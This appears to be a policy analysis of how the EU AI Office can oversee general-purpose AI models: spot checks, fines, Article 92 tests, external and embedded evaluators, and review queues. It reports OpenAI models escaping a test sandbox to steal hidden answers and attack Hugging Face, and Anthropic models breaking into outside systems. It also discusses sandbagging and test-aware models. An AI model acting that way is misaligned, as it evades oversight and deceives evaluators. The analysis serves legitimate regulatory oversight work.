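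Providers' test results are hard to compare. If one company counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, their scores on the same test mean different things. Providers could fix much of this by reporting, on a short standard form, how they scored refusals and cheating, how much computing power each attempt had, and why they stopped testing when they did. The AI Office could propose the form to the taskforce of Code of Practice signatories that it chairs. Otherwise it might have to wait for the Code's next review, due by mid-2027, and a revised Code would apply only to companies that signed it again.

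A taxonomy would show what a provider chose, but not whether its figures are true. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 raised this concern. According to Uuk, its backers include three think tanks (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU should therefore build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

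Compute would be easier to verify than test results, since usage logs, electricity use and cloud bills should roughly agree. Someone has to examine the transcripts or rerun the test to verify a test result.

### Reasons to rely on providers anyway

Providers know their models far better than anyone else because they have the training data, the internal versions without safeguards and the logs of how their own staff use the models. METR learned of some of Sol's misbehaviour only because OpenAI had monitored how Sol was used internally and shared what it found. If the office tried to replace providers' risk assessments with its own, its assessments would probably be worse.

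Providers also risk a fine from the Commission if they give false or incomplete answers. These fines apply most clearly to answers to formal information requests, so the AI Office should use such requests to have providers confirm the most important figures in their Model Reports.

Complainants and whistleblowers can also contradict a provider's account, through channels the AI Office has opened for them. An employee may know that the company repeated a test until its model passed, which no official could discover from a Model Report. The Code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers and reminding staff of the protection policy every year as examples of a healthy risk culture, but not as firm commitments. Many of the employees who would know about such problems also work outside the EU, where its whistleblower law may not protect them.

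The external evaluators that the Code requires are another check. Their reports, where available, go into the Model Report, and the evaluators control publication. External evaluation is probably the strongest safeguard as written, but the provider usually chooses the evaluator, and the exceptions to external testing could cover many models.

These arguments give more reason to think that providers won't lie than that they won't be too optimistic. A provider that picks the most flattering of several defensible scoring rules hasn't given false information, and its employees may see nothing to report. The AI Office therefore has to examine some models itself, even if every provider is honest.

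### How many models spot checks would reach

The office could realistically examine six models closely each year if each examination takes 240 days of staff time. If it picked the six at random, it would reach 18 percent of 33 models but only 3.6 percent of 165. With a new draw each year, a model's chance of being examined at least once in three years would be 45 percent with 33 models and 10 percent with 165.

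Large companies would face much more scrutiny than these figures suggest. OpenAI has eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so the chance that six random checks include at least one of its models is 84 percent. If there were 165 models and OpenAI kept its share, the chance would be 82 percent. The growing number of models hardly matters for a company of that size, as long as the office can learn about the company's other safety work by examining one model. For a company with only one model, the chance of a check falls from 18 to 3.6 percent.

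The office can do better by choosing deliberately. Suppose that it makes a list of the ten models that most need attention, and uses five of its six checks on them and one on the rest:

| | 33 models | 165 models |
|---|---|---|
| All six checks at random | 18% | 3.6% |
| Model on the list of ten | 50% | 50% |
| Model not on the list | 4.3% | 0.6% |

Each model on the list has a 50 percent chance of being drawn in a given year only if the list stays short. If the list grew in proportion to the total number of models, it would have 50 models by the time the total reached 165, and each would have only a 10 percent chance. The office should draw the five models at random each year rather than in rotation, because under a rotation, a provider whose model had just been drawn would know that it would not be drawn again for a while.

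### When cutting corners stops paying

A provider that cares only about money will follow the rules if:

chance of a check × chance that the check finds the problem × fine > gain from cutting corners

Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. It could gain €50 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model early, and a close examination would have a 50 percent chance of discovering this. All of these numbers are invented, as is the more lenient fine of €120 million in the last column.

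| The model's situation | Chance of a check | Expected cost, €600m fine | Expected cost, €120m fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 33, random checks | 18% | €55m | €11m |
| One of 165, random checks | 3.6% | €11m | €2m |
| On the list of ten | 50% | €150m | €30m |
| Not on the list, 165 models | 0.6% | €2m | €0.4m |

With the maximum fine, cutting corners becomes unprofitable once the chance of a check exceeds 16.7 percent. Six random checks a year exceed that threshold only if there are fewer than 36 models. For 165 models, the office would need 28 checks a year, which would take 6,720 days of technical work, and it has about 2,640. Targeting checks at the ten models on the list deters providers from cutting corners on those models but leaves almost no deterrent for the others.

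With the smaller fine, cutting corners is profitable in every row. The office would have to examine more than 83 percent of models to make it unprofitable, so the size of the fines it is willing to impose matters as much as the number of checks. A provider would also lose money if the Commission restricted or withdrew its model, and for a leading model that loss might exceed the fine.

People who report problems can add a lot to the deterrent. If there's a separate 5 percent chance that an employee or customer exposes the shortcut, the expected cost of taking it, with 165 models and random checks, rises from €11 million to €40 million. That's still slightly less than the gain from the shortcut, but most of the €40 million comes from the risk of being reported. Answering reports quickly and protecting informants' identities would take few resources and help make up for the falling number of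 checks per model.

Light checks may also be a better use of time than they seem. A light check takes about 15 days, a sixteenth of the time for a close examination, so it deters as much per day as a close examination if it has a 3 percent chance of finding the problem. But providers would soon learn which inconsistencies staff look for in documents, so the office needs some close examinations to find out what its light checks miss.

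This calculation applies only to companies that cut corners deliberately. A provider that sincerely believes its tests are good enough won't change them because of a possible fine. The office could help such companies more by telling all providers which mistakes it found in the models it examined, without naming anyone.

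## Testing models directly and through outside evaluators

When documents leave doubt about a model's safety, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. The office gained this power on 2 August 2026. The detailed rules for these tests entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### An Article 92 evaluation from start to finish

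The Act sets out the basic sequence, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds most of the procedure.

1. The office establishes its grounds. It is either checking compliance after an information request produced too little, or investigating a systemic risk at EU level. In a compliance case, the file should show what staff asked for and what the answers lacked, because the provider may contest this.
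2. It consults the AI Board, but doesn't need its consent.
3. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.
4. It requests access, stating its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
5. Its own staff or independent experts test the model.
6. It closes the matter, requests measures from the provider, or opens proceedings that may end in a fine.

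The office was in informal contact with many companies well before it had these powers. Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the AI Safety unit, said early in 2026 that it was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico.

Staff can run some tests without a formal access request, because they can download open-weight models and buy ordinary access to most closed ones. With a formal request, the European Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and set a minimum speed so that the tests finish in reasonable time. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what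 the testers do.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to state that access covers two versions of a model, one with its safeguards and one without. Testers need the first to see what an ordinary user can get, and the second to see what someone could get by defeating the safeguards. The final text doesn't mention the two versions, but a provider would struggle to justify withholding a version that its own staff use.

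The implementing regulation adds a faster route than a mitigation request under Article 93, which has to wait for an evaluation. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie case that the provider has broken the Act. It can't use them against a dangerous model whose provider has followed the rules. Articles 92 and 101, the legal basis for the regulation, don't mention interim measures, so the first company to receive such an order may well challenge it in court. Uuk also criticised the draft for allowing interim measures only before proceedings open, and the final text keeps that limit. Before opening a case, the office should therefore decide whether it needs an interim measure.

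The Commission can delay fines longer than tests because it has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. An access request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and doesn't require the office to publish the result. Uuk had asked for redacted summaries, which the office could still publish within the limits of confidentiality. Other providers would then learn which weaknesses to look for.

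### What one evaluation consumes

The table below divides the earlier estimate of 200 days of technical work among the steps and adds 30 days for legal and administrative work. The figure of 20 days of testing per risk comes from the Code of Practice, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Staff days | Working days that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the Board and talk to the provider | 15 | 20 |
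| Write the access decision and wait for access | 15 | 15 |
| Read the documents and set up the tests | 20 | 10 |
| Test four risks, with two people on each | 160 | 20 |
| Write up the result | 20 | 10 |
| **Total** | **230** | **75** |

The testing stage would occupy eight people at once, a third of the unit's technical staff if 24 of its 36 people are technical. The whole process would take 15 weeks. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months, so an evaluation that began on the day of release would end only shortly before they caught up.

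Longer access to models would improve evaluations. Uuk reports that evaluators broadly agree that how thorough they can be depends closely on how long they have with a model, and he thinks current industry practice gives them too little time.

A 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute illustrates the work involved in testing a single risk area. The institute gave each model ten attempts at a simulated network attack with 32 steps. For a test like this, someone has to build and maintain the simulated network, connect each model to it, and read long logs to find out where and why an attempt failed.

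Ten attempts still leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that completes the attack 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9^10), and testers would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent. If a model succeeds three times out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

Counting completed steps gives more information than counting completed attacks, because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If the steps are independent and retries aren't allowed, a model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time will finish all 32 steps in 19 percent of attempts, while one that succeeds 98 percent of the time will finish in 52 percent of attempts.

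Computation could cost about as much as the staff. If each attempt used 100 million tokens at €5 per million, it would cost €500. Ten attempts at each of ten simulations would then cost €50,000, and 29 attempts at each would cost €145,000. The 200 days of technical work would cost about €92,000 at the salaries in the Commission's budget. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation specifies who pays for the computation, so the office should settle this with the provider before testing begins.

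For open-weight models, the office needs hardware instead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 20 chips that each have 140 gigabytes of memory.

The office also needs a secure place to run its tests. The Hugging Face incident began during an evaluation, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in third-party software. They were trying to steal the test's hidden answers, according to The Next Web. Making a provider switch off its logging may also disable an alarm that would detect such an escape, so the office should have its own monitoring running first.

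### Access to the most capable models

Before August 2026, the office depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had produced no agreement. A Commission spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos, which only the UK institute had then tested directly. At the end of July, the AI Office and its external evaluators were still having trouble getting access to some leading models, including Mythos.

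The office can now fine a provider for refusing, which puts it in a much stronger position, but some cases may remain difficult. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected technology and security companies, and a provider that doesn't offer a model to EU customers could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover it. The Commission's broad reading of "placing on the market" would help the office, but no court has tested it.

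Voluntary access is no substitute for these powers, as the UK institute found when Anthropic denied it early access to Mythos 5.1.

The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, which needs to settle, among other things, who gets to use the models. In May, the spokesman named the AI Office, the department it belongs to (DG Connect) and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as possible recipients of OpenAI's model, but gave no details of how they would keep it safe. ENISA could be a useful partner for cyber tests, but the Commission can't hand over its enforcement powers, and the other three specified risks are outside a cybersecurity agency's field.

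Each additional copy of a powerful hacking model is another target for thieves. The office can reduce this risk by testing on the provider's servers, though this would give the provider more opportunity to watch the tests. That seems acceptable for most tests, particularly if the provider has switched off its logging.

### Contractors for each risk area

The office hires most of its outside help through one tender. The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* divides it into six lots. Five cover separate risks, and the sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9.08 million. A LessWrong forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, lists the amount for each risk.

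The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the work on CBRN risks, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The cyber consortium consists of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks.

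| Lot | Value in the tender | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini, Wavestone and LNE |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not identified |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not identified |
| Sociotechnical | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and collaborators |
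| Agentic test interface | About €1.1 million (the remainder) | Not identified |

These are the sums the Commission offered, and the signed contracts may be for different amounts. ITPro doesn't say which tender the cyber consortium won, but the consortium's tasks match those of the cyber lot.

FAR.AI's work will last three years. If the other contracts run as long, the six lots come to about €3 million a year. At an assumed €1,000 a day, this would buy 3,000 days of work a year, slightly more than the 2,640 that the AI Safety unit may have for individual models. But contractors will spend much of that time on workshops about how each risk could arise, new tests and reporting templates, and regular briefings. If a third of the money went to evaluations on demand, it would pay for about five close examinations a year.

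The new tests may be more useful to the office than the extra examinations. The Commission will keep them private so developers can't train their models on the questions, and contractors will connect the tests to specific threats. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, explained the method in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026). Researchers start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, measure how much AI would add to an attacker's capabilities, and then ask whether the increase poses a systemic risk. With a threshold based on this work, officials can explain what a high score means, which they couldn't do with a general biology quiz.

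ITPro suggests that the cyber programme could lead to mandatory audits before companies release their most capable models. Under the current Act, providers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so the contractors' tests can inform a decision to intervene but aren't a condition of release.

### The Scientific Panel and the lead scientific adviser

The 60 members of the Scientific Panel are probably the quickest source of specialists, because the implementing regulation allows the Commission to appoint them to an evaluation directly. To appoint other experts, the Commission needs a call for applicants, a standing list drawn from such a call, or a procurement procedure.

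The panel also advises on how to classify models and assess their risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. Members serve in a personal capacity (European Commission, 2025), and the panel's rules entitle them to payment for tasks the office requests. Most presumably have other jobs. If each gave the office ten days a year, their 600 days would cover three close examinations, assuming the right specialists were free at the same time. The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began.

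The panel's members must be independent from all AI providers. This protects the panel's credibility, but it excludes people who currently test leading models as employees of those providers.

The panel can also add to the office's work, because staff must read the evidence behind each qualified alert it sends, even if the office decides not to act. The office has two weeks to make that decision after receiving an alert, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

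Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, works on the verification and control of AI-enabled systems. According to the European Commission, his role covers innovation and the adoption of AI as well as model testing. One adviser can improve the office's methods and spot weak work by contractors, but he can't do much to increase the number of models it tests.

### Scoring the evaluators that providers hire

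Providers also pay for outside tests, because the Code generally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators. The AI Office plans to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

The AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the aims. Evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were positive overall but suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The office calls its views provisional.

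The criteria apply to evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's June invitation to the workshop, *Call for participants* (2026), excluded the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission appoints itself, who have their own rules.

The office should set separate minimum scores for an evaluator's qualifications and its independence. If the two scores were added together, excellent qualifications could make up for dependence on the company being tested. To judge financial independence, the office should look at the share of income an evaluator gets from each AI developer and the share it gets from the industry as a whole. An evaluator that has an income of €2 million and earns €200,000 from each of four developers gets only 10 percent of its income from any one of them, but 40 percent from the industry.

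High standards for evaluators could lead to less outside evaluation. The Code lets a signatory go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it can't find one, and this is easier to claim when fewer evaluators qualify. The office could limit the problem by publishing a list of evaluators that meet the standard. A provider that claimed it couldn't find one would then have to say which evaluators on the list it had asked.

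The scores would also help the office decide what to test itself. If a high-scoring evaluator has tested a model for cyber risks, staff can spend their 20 days on another risk. An evaluator's low score would be a reason to repeat the test.

### A small pool with overlapping roles

The workshop gives a rough idea of how small the field is. Under the median forecast of 48 new models worldwide in 2028, testing each for all four specified risks would take 192 external tests. That's about ten for each of the 19 organisations, some of which may do more policy work than testing. Fewer tests would be needed if some models qualify as "similarly safe or safer", and new evaluators may enter the market. But the same organisations also have other customers.

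Several outside evaluators already work for more than one government. SecureBio (2026) had won a US government contract for biological threat tests before it won the European one, and Canal has worked with both the EU and the UK. Sharing evaluators helps because an organisation that has built a good test for one government can reuse what it learned. But when a leading model comes out, all their customers will want the same people in the same few weeks.

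Companies also compete for them. Canal told Axios that, several times, UK officials he was working with had given two weeks' notice or less and then taken good jobs at OpenAI.

Moves like these create a conflict of interest that is hard to detect, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may judge it leniently. The implementing regulation deals mainly with past and present ties. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection justifies removal only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

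Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the last three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering the last five. Because so few people are qualified to evaluate AI models, he would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, and after that exclude anyone who had a tie that created a conflict of interest in the previous year. He would also stop evaluators from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment.

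His gradual approach is sensible, but the waiting period might deter good candidates, since a specialist on a short contract could need another job quickly. Paying evaluators during that period would help. The final regulation includes no such restriction.

The regulation also lists previous appointments by the Commission as a factor in judging an expert's independence. The field is so small that the office will have to use the same experts repeatedly, and providers can cite each appointment in an objection. A standing list with a written record of why staff chose each expert would make such objections easier to answer.

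Advisers and contractors can also overlap. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, has publicly advised the office on its priorities, and SaferAI belongs to the CBRN consortium. If the office follows her advice, it should be able to show that it decided independently.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded evaluation, qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An ordinary external evaluator usually sees one version of a model for a few weeks. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites proposals on how to carry out embedded evaluations, for a workshop in January 2027. It cites proposals by the research organisations GovAI and Apollo Research, and by the AI Evaluator Forum, as examples.

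The office has left the main design questions open. It asks whether access should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic, and whether it should include training data, incident records, logs of how the provider uses its own models, and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate if the redactions affect its conclusions.

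That last question matters because METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval before it published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a provider can remove a finding without readers being told, they will assume there was nothing bad to report. Evaluators should at least be able to say that something was left out and whether they still stand by the published conclusion.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company could see much that a test of the finished product misses. They could check whether the company repeated a test until the model passed, or ignored warnings from its own monitoring. They could also examine models that the company uses internally but hasn't released, which is especially useful for assessing the risk of loss of control. They would learn less about manipulation of ordinary users, because that harm occurs outside the company.

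Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, as Martino Lena mentions, whereas the call uses external organisations as evaluators. EU teams would be easier to direct and wouldn't depend on a provider for income, but the office doesn't have enough staff. Two full-time staff at each of five companies would take 2,200 working days a year, more than four-fifths of the technical time that the AI Safety unit may have for individual models.

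Either approach would probably need the companies' agreement. The Commission can demand employee-level access to a model, but the AI Act gives it no power to place people in a provider's offices or interview its staff for months. Anthropic has already committed to embedded evaluators. If another provider makes the same commitment during a structured dialogue, the Commission could make it binding under Article 93.

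People who work alongside a company's staff for a year may also start to share the staff's assumptions. The office's call mentions rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Each newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems, so it would be better to replace one member of a team at a time.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may act more safely than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do worse on a dangerous task than it could, which evaluators call "sandbagging". In either case, a reassuring result could be wrong even if the provider and the evaluator have both been honest.

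Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR said was "not robust to sandbagging". METR had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk argues that testers who can only send questions and read answers may be unable to detect sandbagging, and that the office therefore needs access to the weights and infrastructure.

Switching off the provider's logging stops the company from noticing the test and adjusting the model, but the model itself can still pick up clues from the task that it is being tested. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, examine the model's reasoning and internal activity, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. Those records are usually inside the company, which is a good argument for embedded evaluation.

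None of these methods is conclusive, and they take time from the most skilled testers, so a credible evaluation may become more expensive as models get better at recognising tests. The office should treat a dangerous result as stronger evidence than a safe one, because completing a harmful task under fair conditions shows that the model is capable of it.

### Which tests to run on every model

Automated testing would let the office check models it has no time to examine closely. The agentic test interface in the tender's sixth lot could become the basis for this, because it would connect different models to the same tasks.

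| Test | Can software run and score it? | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous subjects | Yes | Replacing questions that have leaked |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Mostly | Checking a sample of unclear answers |
| Simulated network attacks and other long tasks | Mostly | Reading logs for cheating and near misses |
| Expert attempts to defeat safeguards | Partly | Finding new methods of attack |
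| Studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task | No | Volunteers, supervisors and specialists to judge the results |
| Studies of persuasion and manipulation | Partly | Real participants |
| Security and safety practices of the provider | No | Document checks and interviews |

Suppose an automated set of tests takes three staff days per model, mostly spent connecting the model and checking odd results. Under the earlier plan for 130 models at the end of 2028, 80 would get no attention that year. Testing those 80 automatically would take 240 staff days, about the same as one close examination and three light checks. It seems worth giving up those four reviews to get some evidence about each of the 80 models.

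The tests would also raise false alarms. If five of the 130 models were dangerous, and the tests flagged 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of the others, they would flag about 17 models, only four or five of them dangerous. The office could examine about eight closely, so staff would need a quick second check, such as reading the logs of the highest-scoring attempts, to decide which to pursue.

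Staff could probably run these tests through a public API as part of ordinary monitoring, without the Article 92 procedure. But the public version's safeguards may block the tasks and hide what the model can do, so staff would need a version without safeguards for the dangerous subjects. Requesting one separately for every model would take up much of the time that automation saves. The office could instead ask each provider, during a structured dialogue, for standing access to new models for a fixed set of tests. With 12 providers, it would need 12 agreements, and it could rerun the tests whenever a model changed.

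## Judging whether oversight is spread too thin

Every model above 10^25 FLOP creates some work for the AI Office, even if nobody examines the model closely. Providers submit notifications and reports through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission. Someone has to open each document and decide whether it needs an answer. If the same people also examine the most capable models, paperwork from a hundred ordinary models slows down the most important examinations.

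### How a small increase in work causes long delays

Delays can become serious well before a team has more work than it can do. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Suppose that models needing a review arrive at random, that one team takes them in order of arrival, and that the length of a review varies randomly (with what statisticians call an exponential distribution). The average time from a model's arrival to the end of its review, in years, is then:

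mean time = 1 / (reviews the team can do per year − models that arrive per year)

A team that can do 12 reviews a year needs one month for an average review, so the rest of the time in this table is spent waiting.

| Models arriving per year | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to a finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2 months | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 6 months | 5 |
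| 11 | 92% | 12 months | 11 |

The eleventh model adds six months to the average, more than the first ten combined. With 12 arrivals, the queue would grow indefinitely.

A team needs spare capacity to clear a backlog. If three models arrive in a month when the team expected one, it has two extra reviews to do. A team that can do six more reviews a year than it normally needs to will catch up in about four months. A team that can do only one more will take about two years, and it will probably have another busy month before then.

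The formula overstates the delay if review times are predictable. If every review took exactly a month, the average delay would be 3.5 months with 10 arrivals a year and 6.5 months with 11. The office also hears about many models before their release, so it can plan ahead. But if competing developers release their models within days of each other, the wait will be longer.

Capacity for 12 reviews a year is a generous assumption for the AI Safety unit. At 220 days per review, they would take all of the 2,640 technical days that the unit may have for individual models, leaving nothing for paperwork. Suppose instead that paperwork takes five days per model each year, and that eight frontier models a year need a review:

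| Models open to enforcement | Days of paperwork | Reviews the team can still do | Mean time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (end of 2026) | 160 | 11.3 | 3.7 months |
| 92 (end of 2027) | 460 | 9.9 | 6.3 months |
| 130 (end of 2028) | 650 | 9.0 | 11.5 months |

Each row has the same number of frontier models, but the wait for a frontier review triples because the team spends more time on the other models' paperwork.

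Epoch AI found that the most capable model held that position for a median of about seven weeks. That is shorter than every average in the two tables, and less than half of the 15 weeks that a full Article 92 evaluation would probably take. A late review would miss the period when the model was the most capable one available, but it would still be useful, since the model may have millions of users and its successor may come from the same pre-training run.

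### Putting frontier models first

The AI Office doesn't have to review models in order of arrival. If the leading model changes about every seven weeks, roughly seven new leaders arrive each year. (This is a rough conversion, because a median isn't an average.) Suppose that they are seven of the 11 models arriving each year, and that the team can do 12 reviews:

| Order of work | Mean time for frontier models | Mean time for other models |
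|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 12 months | 12 months |
| Frontier models first, once the current review ends | 3.2 months | 27.4 months |
| Frontier models first, interrupting other reviews | 2.4 months | 28.8 months |

The average over all 11 models is still 12 months in each row, so the office can shorten the wait for frontier models only by lengthening it for the others. Waiting more than two years for a review is almost the same as not getting one, so the office would also need light checks and automated tests for trailing models.

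If frontier models can interrupt other reviews, the frontier average no longer depends on how many trailing models are waiting. It is 1/(12 − 7) of a year, or 2.4 months. But paperwork reduces the team's capacity. If it leaves time for only nine reviews a year, the frontier average rises to six months, even with the best possible ordering.

The team would need capacity for about 15 reviews a year to bring the frontier average below seven weeks. Shortening reviews would be cheaper than hiring more staff. The office could begin each review with the risk that worries staff most and continue only if the results are bad. It could also give the paperwork to people who don't do technical reviews.

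### Signs that an outsider can check

Outsiders can't see the office's queue, but they can look for its effects in public statements, providers' documents and press reports.

| Sign | What to measure | What would suggest thin oversight |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Days from a frontier release or serious incident to the office's first question about it | Longer delays as more models cross the line |
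| Independent tests | Share of frontier models that someone other than the provider has tested, for each specified risk | A falling share, or results that arrive after a newer model has taken the lead |
| Answers to reports | Share of incident reports and Model Reports that get a substantive answer | Providers file reports and hear nothing |
| Follow-up | Days from a provider's reply to the next step, such as more questions, a test or a closed file | Long silences, or the same general questions again |

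It's best to measure each sign separately for frontier and trailing models. If the office is slow only with trailing models, its triage may be working as intended. If it's just as slow with frontier models, the paperwork is probably crowding out the more important reviews.

The number of information requests the AI Office sends is a poor measure of oversight. A short-staffed office can send the same letter to 30 companies in a day, but it needs much longer to read the replies and question the weak ones.

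### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. The legal news site Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen on 26 August about requests sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

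The requests on safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request, because the office had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October she told a group of news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

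The other requests asked companies about copyright and their training data. They went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq put the number of these companies at more than 30, but TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave "more than 30" as the total for the safety and copyright requests combined. On either account, the number of companies that received safety questions is unknown. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

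The AI Office sent these requests 22 days after gaining the power to make them, in the middle of the summer holidays, which suggests that staff had prepared the questions in advance. They had known about the gaps since at least March, when an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026).

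The round was more selective than Christoph's proposal to send a request to every signatory. This saves reading time but leaves the office without a common set of answers for comparing all the leading providers. It knows some of them only through informal talks.

Reading thirty replies on training data also takes time, about 90 working days if we assume three days each. That is about half the technical time for one close examination. This probably did little harm to safety work if the Regulation and Compliance unit read the replies, but if the AI Safety unit read them, it is a good example of routine work crowding out frontier reviews.

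A company can cause further delay by ignoring a request. Euractiv reports that the Commission can then send a second one, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. An outsider counting the days to a final answer should therefore allow for two requests.

### The agent incidents as a test of the office

Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office an early test. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

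According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that the two companies had privately told them about the cases before going public. The officials said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The AI Office couldn't yet use its formal powers, which began on 2 August.

The August requests covered security and monitoring, so they were relevant to the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. The table gives the delay from three possible starting points.

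| Starting point | Days to the general requests (24 August) | Days to the incident questions (6 November) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says its models were responsible (21 July) | 34 | 108 |
| Anthropic discloses its incidents (30 July) | 25 | 99 |
| The office gains its powers (2 August) | 22 | 96 |

By this measure, the office asked general questions quickly but was slow to ask specific ones. Ninety-six days is about twice as long as the leading model typically stays in the lead. The office may have asked about the incidents informally in the meantime, since Regnier said in late August that it had very recently discussed cybersecurity risks with both companies.

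It may also have been waiting for the companies' final incident reports, which signatories can send up to 60 days after an incident is resolved. If OpenAI resolved the Hugging Face incident by the end of July, its final report was due by the end of September. That would explain part of the delay, but more than five weeks would remain unexplained.

The content of the November questions is more worrying than their date. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the AI Office had worked through the incident reports as they arrived, it would probably have asked for a total much earlier.

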